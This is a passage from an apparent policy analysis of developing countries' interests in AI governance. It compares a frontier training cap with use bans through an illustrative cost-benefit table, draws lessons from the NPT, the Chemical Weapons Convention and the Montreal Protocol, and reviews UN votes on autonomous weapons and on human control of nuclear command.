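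Inspection is a lighter burden for a country with three sites to declare than for one with three hundred. A country with few sites loses more from the American and Chinese veto over mid-sized training runs than from inspection, because the veto reduces its control.

### Chip export controls as a source of distrust

Governments that buy chips have already seen the United States restrict chip exports for its own purposes. Cai and Guan list American export rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which Washington rescinded that May. The 2025 rule limited the chips and model weights that companies could send to "Tier 2" countries. *The case for undoing Biden's AI diffusion*, an American advocacy article from From the New World, complained that this raised the price of American AI in the developing world and helped Chinese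 suppliers. The article was concerned with American market share, but buyers had a different reason to complain, because Washington alone decided to make the rule and to drop it.

A training cap could rely on the same tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that could work through supply-chain controls, licensing and export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a scheme of frontier regulation. Under either plan, a country that imports chips would depend on permission from abroad, as it does under an export control.

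Some advocates of restraint have given buyers more reason to be suspicious. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models. The Irish Times reported that he also urged Washington to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and asked that any global decision on pace protect "the lead of the US and its allies". A minister in Jakarta could reasonably see that as an export control justified on safety grounds. The suspicion is less fair to the MIRI draft, which would stop American and Chinese companies first.

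Distrust also changes which supplier a country turns to. The Tony Blair Institute's *How leaders in the Global South can devise AI regulation* describes American chip controls as part of a wider contest that puts countries under more pressure to side with one bloc. At the BRICS summit, Xi Jinping promised help with an open-source AI community, which would build on the open-weight models that Chinese companies already publish. CSIS's *An Open Door* describes a fear in developing countries of a new digital colonialism if they cannot adapt existing models or build their own. Open-weight models ease part of that fear, but Cai and Guan caution that users cannot independently audit them or substantially change their core behaviour, and that running them still requires chips and skilled staff. Even so, a cap that stopped new open-weight models would remove the substitute that many countries rely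 on when American companies or officials restrict supply.

### Present harms and future risks

Cai and Guan argue that for many developing countries the urgent questions about AI concern farm early-warning systems, public health, schooling and digital identity, and seldom catastrophic risk from frontier models. They say that if international rules cover only the most dangerous models and ignore missing infrastructure, the rules will go beyond what these countries can do. They support this mainly with figures on internet use and data centres, so it is a judgement about what countries need, and a government's own view could differ. They looked at about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, and they describe China's own initiatives favourably.

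*The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, a report for an AI governance hackathon, argues that low- and middle-income countries are the most exposed to harm from companies that profit from watching people and taking their data. Neither practice requires a frontier model, so a training cap would do little to prevent them.

The AI summits offer little evidence that talk of catastrophe pushes such problems aside. Uribe Terán traces their agenda from the gravest frontier risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to inclusion and the digital divide in Seoul in May 2024, and then to access, the environment and global governance in Paris in February 2025. The agenda moved towards what developing countries had asked for. Crowding out could still happen in a small ministry, where the same few officials would have to answer letters about superintelligence and regulate credit-scoring software.

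Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, worried that developing countries might come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their growth, and so back weaker international rules and attract developers with lax data and labour laws. The researchers, who have ties to Kenya's ILINA Program, argued that countries such as India and Singapore could matter a good deal to the control of catastrophic risk. Developers might train models in data centres there or hire local workers to rate models' answers, and local engineers might make an openly published model more dangerous. These countries' governments could also shape a treaty, as India's did when it pressed for lighter duties on poorer countries in the Paris climate agreement.

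Events since 2023 have supported the diplomatic part of that argument better than the technical part. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country, and the UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue open to all its members. Cai and Guan describe Saudi Arabia and the Emirates spending oil wealth to become regional centres for AI, but the frontier developers are still American and Chinese. The belief that Abungu and colleagues feared has spread. The BRICS declaration, for example, called AI an "immense opportunity" for growth. But concern for safety remains. At the same summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed outside checks on AI companies and, as ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution* reports, proposed an international mechanism for evaluating AI independently.

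Abungu and colleagues also advised bringing these countries into negotiations early, because governments that have to fight for a voice will distrust the result. The MIRI draft instead begins with a council of two members, which leaves these countries out at the start.

### The comparison as a sum

A government can set out the choice as a sum:

Net benefit = harm avoided − compliance cost − lost access − loss of autonomy

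Harm avoided is the yearly damage the rule prevents. For a rare disaster, this is the yearly chance of the disaster, times the damage it would do to the country, times the share of the risk the rule removes. Compliance cost covers inspectors, paperwork and cancelled contracts. Lost access is the value of AI that people can no longer use or must pay more for. Loss of autonomy is the value the country places on the choices it hands to others.

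Kalaro and Vandera are two invented countries. Kalaro is small and poor, and buys all its AI abroad. It resembles the countries Cai and Guan call development-first, which include most members of the African Union. Vandera is large, has its own data centres and wants its own models. It resembles the countries they call sovereignty-shaping, which include India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In this example, an AI disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and would cost Kalaro $20 billion and Vandera $400 billion. A cap on AI capability halves that chance, so it avoids $10 million of expected harm a year in Kalaro and $200 million in Vandera. The figures below are also made up, and are in millions of dollars a year, averaged over ten years.

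| Country and rule | Harm avoided | Compliance cost | Lost access | Loss of autonomy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaro, ban on live face recognition | 30 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Kalaro, training cap | 10 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Vandera, ban on live face recognition | 300 | 150 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Vandera, training cap | 200 | 40 | 100 | 150 | −90 |

On these numbers, both countries do better with the use ban, and only Vandera has a reason to oppose the cap. Whether Kalaro gains from the cap depends on its access to models. If the cap made models so expensive that Kalaro's loss from reduced access rose from 4 to 8, its net benefit would fall from 3 to −1. Vandera's largest loss is autonomy. It would break even under the cap if that loss fell from 150 to 60, perhaps because it won a seat on the governing council or a promise of access to the leaders' existing models.

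The yearly chance of disaster matters most in this comparison, and nobody can measure it. If it is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the cap is worth 13 to Kalaro and 110 to Vandera, and both should prefer it to the use ban. Two honest governments could disagree about the cap just because they trust different forecasters.

The table also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose each government counts harm its own police do to citizens at only a third of its full weight. The face-recognition ban then scores −8 for Kalaro's government and −120 for Vandera's, so both would prefer the cap to the ban, though Vandera's would still prefer neither. The common claim that developing countries favour use bans can therefore be true of a country's people but not of its government.

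Kalaro has another reason to hold off on signing. A cap would protect it by restraining American and Chinese companies, and it would get most of that protection without signing. A small country might therefore support a cap but not join, unless staying out carried a penalty, as it would under the MIRI draft, which cuts outsiders off from AI chips.

### Why a poor country might want a cap most

The example assumes that a disaster harms each country in proportion to its size, but poor countries may be hit harder. Abungu and colleagues recall how long poor countries waited for HIV drugs. World Trade Organization members agreed only in November 2001 that patent rules should not stand in the way of public health, and countries without drug factories had to wait until August 2003 for permission to import cheap copies. If somebody used AI to make a new pathogen, a country with few hospitals and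 no vaccine plant could expect to wait for medicines again. A cyberattack that a rich country's banks could recover from quickly might stop payments for weeks in a country whose government has few security engineers. If poor countries are hit harder, the figure for harm avoided in Kalaro's row is too low.

Dependence on foreign models also brings a political danger. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small groups will first use frontier AI to seize lasting power in countries that use it but don't produce it, because the safeguards that protect people in the producing countries do not extend to them. This is a forecast, and concern about dependence can also be a reason to oppose a cap. If two governments controlled all advanced training, everyone else would be more dependent on them. Kumari (2026), writing from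 New Delhi in *AI slow down*, raises a similar worry that countries outside the contest between the United States and China will have less influence over the rules.

The case for limiting AI capability is stronger when it is based on access to AI. In 2026, developers have delayed products even though no treaty required them to. The Indian Express reported that Meta held back its Muse AI agent over safety concerns and that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Developers may never release a model they cannot control, and a company that releases one in stages may well start with its richest customers. A limit that gives safety work time to catch up could therefore bring useful models to developing countries such as Nigeria sooner, though no one has shown that it would.

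### What the later evidence should show

If national interest explains what governments do, several things should follow.

- In earlier treaties, developing countries should have accepted limits on technology they lacked more readily when they got technology or money in return and when the leading states gave something up too.
- At the UN, they should vote heavily for bans on weapons and military practices that they do not have. Opposition and abstentions should come mostly from states that have nuclear weapons or that build or buy autonomous ones.
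- In statements on frontier AI, almost all should ask for chips, training and money. Objections to a cap should come from countries with plans to train their own models, such as India or the Emirates. If the poorest states object just as strongly, distrust probably matters more to them than cost.
- In national law, bans on what fraudsters and companies do should be common, and bans on what the police already do should be rare or full of exemptions.
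- In surveys, citizens should back limits on surveillance more firmly than their governments do. Support for a cap should drop when the question mentions losing access to AI. If it doesn't, the fear of a kicked-away ladder belongs more to officials than to the public.

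## What earlier arms and environment treaties offered developing countries

Three treaties allow a rough test of whether payment, access and sacrifices by the leading states make developing countries more willing to accept limits. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 bars most states from having nuclear weapons but lets five keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992 forbids every member to make or hold toxic chemicals for hostile purposes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of certain ozone-destroying chemicals any member may produce or consume, but it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, after 1990, money. Almost every developing country eventually joined all three, so the useful evidence is which countries held out, for how long, and what changed their minds.

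### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Article II forbids all other members to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also requires those other members, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

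The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made two promises to members that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to peaceful nuclear energy, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge, with due regard for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. Article IV sets no budget and doesn't list what suppliers must deliver, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarming. Members can't easily make these promises more specific, because an amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

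Almost all developing countries joined the treaty anyway. It has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Of the 134 countries on the Group of 77's list, only India, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Some countries with nuclear programmes of their own waited for decades, with South Africa joining in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The choice was easier for most of the others, because a country with no prospect of building a bomb lost little by promising not to and gained if its neighbours promised the same.

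India had more to lose from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty would have confirmed China's right to keep its weapons while requiring India to do without. During the negotiations, Indian diplomats argued that the nuclear states should accept obligations that balanced everyone else's, and Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory ever since. India tested a device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against supplying states that do not accept full inspection. This gave India much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that Article IV offers, and it kept its weapons. Governments of other large countries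 could reasonably conclude that they would gain by refusing to join a treaty.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, the original five plus North Korea and three states that never joined the treaty (India, Pakistan and Israel). The treaty has done much less to make the original five disarm.

### Why the 2026 review conference failed

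Members review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty about every five years and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. The latest review ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 reviews had. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, also works by consensus.

The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. American and Israeli aircraft had attacked Iran in February, and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites the previous June. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which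 were under IAEA safeguards. Many other states wanted the document to express concern at the IAEA's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who chaired the meeting, decided there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

Commentators disagree about how much else was wrong. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames deadlock over a single regional issue and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' resistance to talking seriously about disarmament. The drafting history supports both views. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear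 nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that an appeal to the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals that expired in February, was also dropped from the text. Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the document would have asked the nuclear states for little more than "constructive dialogue".

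Ireland, writing also for five other non-nuclear states (Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), complained that the nuclear states had shown too little flexibility. In October a UN General Assembly committee voted 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions, to call on the nuclear states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate disarmament. Jiji Press (2026) reports that China and Russia voted against, while the United States and France abstained. In late November Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

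### Banning a purpose and leaving the industry alone

A treaty on chemical weapons was harder to draft because many of the ingredients also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas. A list of banned substances would either have closed civilian factories or missed weapons made from new recipes.

The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) defines chemical weapons by their purpose. They include all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes, as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work, protection against chemical weapons, military purposes that do not depend on poisoning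 people, and law enforcement. A pen factory may hold a few tonnes of thiodiglycol if it needs that much to make ink. A state that holds 500 tonnes and has no ink industry is probably in breach, even if it has not filled any shells.

The rule therefore depends on intention, like a ban on a use, but it applies much earlier. It bars members from developing, producing or stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them. It also covers new chemicals without being revised, whereas a compute cap needs repeated revision. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of the Novichok family. The criterion covered this agent even though it was not on any of the convention's lists.

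Inspectors use the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), negotiators sorted chemicals into three schedules by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness. Plants that handle scheduled chemicals are subject to verification, as are some that make unscheduled organic chemicals. Members declare their stocks and production sites within 30 days of the convention taking effect for them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then checks the declarations on site. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), the convention has about 200 pages of verification procedures, which extend to commercial plants making dual-use chemicals, whereas the biological weapons treaty has no formal measures for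 checking compliance.

A member that suspects another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a challenge inspection. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students who simulate the organisation's meetings, lists these inspections alongside routine visits and investigations of alleged use. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would require its council's consent. The chemical rule is much stronger as written, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

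Developing countries gave up little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, because few had chemical weapons and the convention protects trade in chemicals for every other purpose. Its preamble links that trade to the economic and technological development of all members. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, list the promotion of peaceful chemistry among the aims of the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty. The convention set up no fund for destruction, and each state with stocks had to pay to destroy them. Russia and the United States paid most of the cost, and the United States did not finish until July 2023. India also had stocks and had destroyed them by 2009. When the convention took effect in April 1997, it had 87 members, including India and China. By the start of 2025, the only Group of 77 members still outside it were Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan.

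Governments kept an exception for law enforcement in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not use tear gas "as a method of warfare", but their police may use it on crowds at home. Negotiators of a treaty on AI surveillance would face pressure to include a similar exception, which would remove most of the protection because police are the main users of the technology.

### Ten extra years and a fund

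The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. When governments signed the protocol in 1987, developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88 percent of the CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*).

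The original Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year delay their cuts by ten years. It also loosely promised subsidies and technical information. India and China stayed out, insisting that industrialised countries pay all the extra costs of the change. They had some bargaining power. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four, and with 1.1 billion people, China alone could have used 330,000 tonnes a year without exceeding the limit per person. According to Pfluger, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled the world's 1986 production baseline even if all four had obeyed the protocol.

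The parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it in London in June 1990. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) sets up a Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, meaning the extra cost of switching from the old chemicals to substitutes. The money had to be additional to existing aid. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, which in practice meant mainly China and India. A developing country can notify the secretariat that it is unable to comply because the money or technology has not arrived, and the penalties procedure then stops until the parties have met to consider the case. Later changes to the cuts would need a majority of the developing members as well as a majority of the rest. The previous voting rule had counted consumption, which favoured rich countries.

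The amendment also used trade restrictions to press countries to join. From 1 January 1993, no member could export the main CFCs to a country outside the protocol, and members had already stopped importing them from those countries. A small country that made no CFCs would lose its legal supply for repairing refrigerators unless it joined or could show that it was following the rules anyway.

The Dutch government's register of members for the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* shows when developing countries responded. The table counts countries on today's Group of 77 list, including China.

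| Period | Group of 77 members joining | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 to June 1990, before the fund | 27 | 0.8 |
| July 1990 to June 1992 | 15 | 0.6 |
| July 1992 to December 1993 | 42 | 2.3 |
| 1994 and later | 50 | |

Accessions slowed for two years after the agreement on the fund, then came almost four times as fast in the months around the start of the export ban. The London Amendment also came into force in August 1992, so the dates alone do not show whether the fund or the threat of the ban led countries to join. The 27 early members, including Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, show that some developing countries did not need a fund to join.

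The promised benefits and the threat of trade sanctions both seem to have influenced China and India, the two most important holdouts. China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992, though Pfluger dates both to June 1990, when the parties struck the London deal. In Pfluger's account, China wanted money and technology to keep its exporters competitive, and its environment agency saw a chance to gain authority. India remained reluctant. About two-thirds of its users of the controlled chemicals were small and informal businesses that officials did not know how to find. Its government feared dependence on substitute chemicals that India could not produce, and critics spoke of "green imperialism". India joined because that was the best way to get the benefits and avoid trade sanctions.

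The fund's budget has continued to grow, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a record $965 million for 2024–2026. It also reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Since 2016 members have agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the protocol's technical panel estimates that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion will be needed for 2027–2029. When governments met in Kigali in November 2026 to settle the next budget, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended a sum close to the last one, below even the lower estimate.

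### The three bargains compared

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Five states keep the weapons | One ban for everyone | One goal, with ten more years for developing countries |
| Access | Peaceful nuclear technology, no amounts stated | Trade in chemicals for permitted purposes | Transfer of substitutes and the technology to make them |
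| Payment | None fixed | None for destroying stocks | Fund for agreed extra costs |
| Verification | Inspection of non-nuclear states | Declarations and inspection in all members, including industry | National reports on production and trade |
| Group of 77 members that never joined | India, Pakistan, South Sudan | Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan | None |

Nearly all developing countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being paid, even though the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Payment and concessions by the leading countries therefore only partly explain why developing countries join treaties. Equal treatment mattered to countries that could plausibly have built what a treaty banned, above all India, which rejected the nuclear treaty but was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This fits the argument from national interest about a cap on AI training,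 which holds that Kenya has little to give up and India a good deal.

Treaties that offered access in exchange for restraint held up best where members could tell whether they had received the access. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government can check whether the Multilateral Fund paid for a new refrigerator plant, and can cite a shortfall as a reason for missing a target. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a government that is never offered a reactor has no comparable remedy. Access can also undermine restraint. Iran has enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while maintaining that its programme is civilian, and Article IV of the treaty protects civilian programmes.

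### Where AI breaks the comparison

All three treaties control physical things. A tonne of thiodiglycol can only be in one place, and an inspector can compare the amount with the factory's output. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. The "types and quantities" test therefore fails for models, since a single copy can serve both a vaccine laboratory and someone designing a pathogen. The test could work for chips. A treaty that required a cluster's size to fit its declared purpose might leave a weather service with 24 chips alone, whereas MIRI's draft would require the cluster to be registered.

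Supplying a reactor or a refrigerant plant is expensive, but the owner of a finished AI model can give another government a copy almost for free. The recipient would still need chips to run it. Countries that lead in AI could offer existing models in return for a cap on new ones. They would have to trust each recipient not to leak the weights or remove the safeguards, and they could not take the copy back.

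Frontier AI also has few producers, as nuclear weapons did in 1967, when five states had tested them. Almost all frontier developers are in two countries that depend on a handful of chip factories, which makes a treaty easier to police. But having so few producers weakens most developing countries' bargaining position. China and India got their fund under the Montreal Protocol because their own factories and growing markets could have undone the protocol. On AI, the states with similar leverage are those that could host large training runs, such as India and the Emirates. Payments for restraint might then go to the better-off developing countries and miss the poorest, unless the poorest bargained as a bloc.

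The biggest difference is probably that there is no agreed substitute for an AI model that governments forbid. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, so the fund only had to pay for the change. An older or smaller model is enough for many tasks, but a country that wants the strongest model for its industries or armed forces would not accept a weaker one as equivalent. Bans on uses are easier in this respect. If a treaty requires a person to approve each strike, the army can still strike, and police who lose live face recognition can still search recordings after a crime.

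The Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period for developing countries doesn't transfer well to a cap on AI capability. Ozone damage built up slowly, so ten more years of modest use by poor countries made a limited difference. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, as MIRI's draft estimates, a country would need only about 1/59,000 as much at the end of a ten-year grace period as at the start. If one dangerous training run could cause a catastrophe, a single exempt country could defeat the treaty. A grace period for a ban on surveillance would be workable, but it would harm the people under surveillance.

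Paying developing countries to accept a cap on AI would also be harder than it was under the Montreal Protocol. At the 2025 price in MIRI's paper, India's planned pool of 38,000 chips would cost nearly $1.2 billion if they were all H100s, which is more than the Montreal fund's record three-year budget for all developing countries. Looking only at environmental agreements, Pfluger concluded in 2010 that other problems would probably not follow Montreal's example without clearly defined and feasible payments, balanced by a threat of sanctions. A cap on AI could be backed by a threat to restrict the supply of chips, but there is no agreed measure of what to pay.

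### What AI proposals have borrowed

Recent proposals for AI draw mainly on the nuclear model, including the Global Call's IAEA-style inspectorate and the wording of MIRI's draft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the newest chips depend on membership, which resembles the nuclear treaty's rule that members may supply nuclear material only where inspectors can track it.

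MIRI's version improves on the nuclear bargain in one way that matters to India: it would give no separate class of states a right to continue what others must stop. But existing models would stay legal, much as weapons tested before 1967 did, and the first council would consist only of the United States and China. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol responded to a similar complaint by requiring a majority of developing members to approve later changes to the cuts. Such a rule for adjusting a compute limit would cost the leading states no money, but each would give up its veto.

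## How developing countries voted on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and in December 2025 it voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command and control. These votes are the strongest evidence available of where governments stand on use-based rules, because each of the 193 members has one vote, no member has a veto, and the UN records how each government voted. But these resolutions are only recommendations, so a government that votes yes takes on no legal duty.

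UN members vote on each text twice. The first vote is in October or November in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. The second is in the full General Assembly, usually in December. The two counts can differ by a dozen votes, mostly because some delegations miss one of the meetings.

### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

| Year | What the Assembly asked for | First Committee (yes–no–abstained) | Full Assembly (yes–no–abstained) |
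|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, resolution 78/241 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024, resolution 79/62 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all members | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025, resolution 80/57 | Further work in Geneva on the elements of an agreement | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an agreement | 163 in favour | Due in December |

Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has been high and roughly level since the first vote. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) treated the rise from 152 to 166 yes votes in the full Assembly as a sign of growing support, but yes votes in the committee fell from 164 to 161 and then to 156, before recovering to 163. The Assembly vote of 152 took place on 22 December 2023, when some delegations had probably left for the holidays. In 2024 the count rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the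 Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. All five are developing countries, and none had changed its position on the weapons.

The 2026 figure of 163 comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes it as referring to a "call by 163 states". These are almost certainly yes votes in the First Committee, because the campaign group Stop Killer Robots used the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2026, and the number in its matching headline for the previous year's committee vote, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), was the number of yes votes.

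None of these resolutions bans anything. The 2024 text noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a treaty but did not start negotiations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them. In 2025 the Assembly asked the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, to work towards completing a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". A government that wants a weak agreement could still vote for the 2025 resolution.

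Governments can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, which sometimes reveal reservations. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee, reports in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) that one operative paragraph of the 2025 text received 138 yes votes in the full Assembly, with 5 against and 14 abstentions. Twenty fewer states voted on that paragraph than on the whole text, which explains most of the drop from the 164 yes votes the whole text received. But abstentions doubled, so a few governments that accepted the resolution disliked part of it.

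### The developing countries that held back

In the full Assembly in December 2023, India and Mali voted no. Nine other countries on the Group of 77's list abstained: China, Iran, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Niger had voted no in the committee seven weeks earlier. In 2024 only Belarus, Russia and North Korea voted no, and of these only North Korea belongs to the group. In December 2025 Burundi and North Korea voted no, while Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

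If states voted according to national interest, those that build or buy autonomous weapons would be reluctant to restrict them. That fits China, India, Iran and North Korea, which make their own missiles or armed drones, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which spend heavily on foreign arms. It doesn't explain the reluctance of Burundi, Madagascar, Nicaragua or South Sudan.

Alliances probably explain some of these cases. Russia voted against the resolution every year. By 2023 the military governments of Mali and Niger were turning away from France, and Mali already relied on Russian fighters. Nicaragua co-sponsored a Russian resolution on civilian AI in 2026. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* links the change to President Trump's return. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is a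 close ally of Trump. On the day Argentina abstained on autonomous weapons, it was the only country to join the United States and Israel in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

A government that supports a narrower rule may also abstain. In 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but they did not extend this to developing them. China's abstentions are therefore weak evidence that it rejects every rule on autonomous weapons.

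Some developing countries have gone further than the resolutions. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that more than 30 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the Belén Communiqué in February 2023, calling for the urgent negotiation of a binding agreement "with prohibitions and regulations". Fifteen Caribbean states made their own declaration that September. These statements are better evidence of support for a ban than the Assembly votes, since their signatories explicitly asked for a treaty. The statements don't bind later governments, as the abstentions of Argentina and Nicaragua in 2025 suggest.

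### Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

Mexico and other members proposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, as NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. The Assembly demanded that, until all nuclear weapons are gone, humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states that had not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this and state that such systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also called for work on common understandings and confidence-building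 measures in existing disarmament forums, and put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. States voted separately on this last, procedural step, with 104 in favour, 8 against and 44 abstaining.

The preamble gives two main reasons. AI could shorten the time people have to decide and respond, which is most dangerous in the decision to launch, and it could produce false or misleading outputs. The paragraph on false or misleading outputs mentions hallucinations, malfunctions and people's tendency to trust machines too readily. It also went to a separate vote and passed by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions.

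Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Several of them already accept part of what it demands. The preamble notes that in November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that France and Britain describe human control as a long-standing policy.

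The Assembly asked for more than those pledges. It demanded human control and oversight of the launch decision and the systems around it, including warning satellites, communications networks and planning software. It also asked the nuclear states to publish their policies and reaffirmed that only the elimination of nuclear weapons offers an absolute guarantee against their use. A government that would never let software launch a missile could have objected to any of these points, so a vote against 80/23 is poor evidence that a government wants automated launch.

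China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, did not vote against, and all three explained their positions to the committee. China's existing pledge may have made the demand easier to accept. India's published 2003 nuclear doctrine already leaves the authority to order a nuclear strike with its political leaders.

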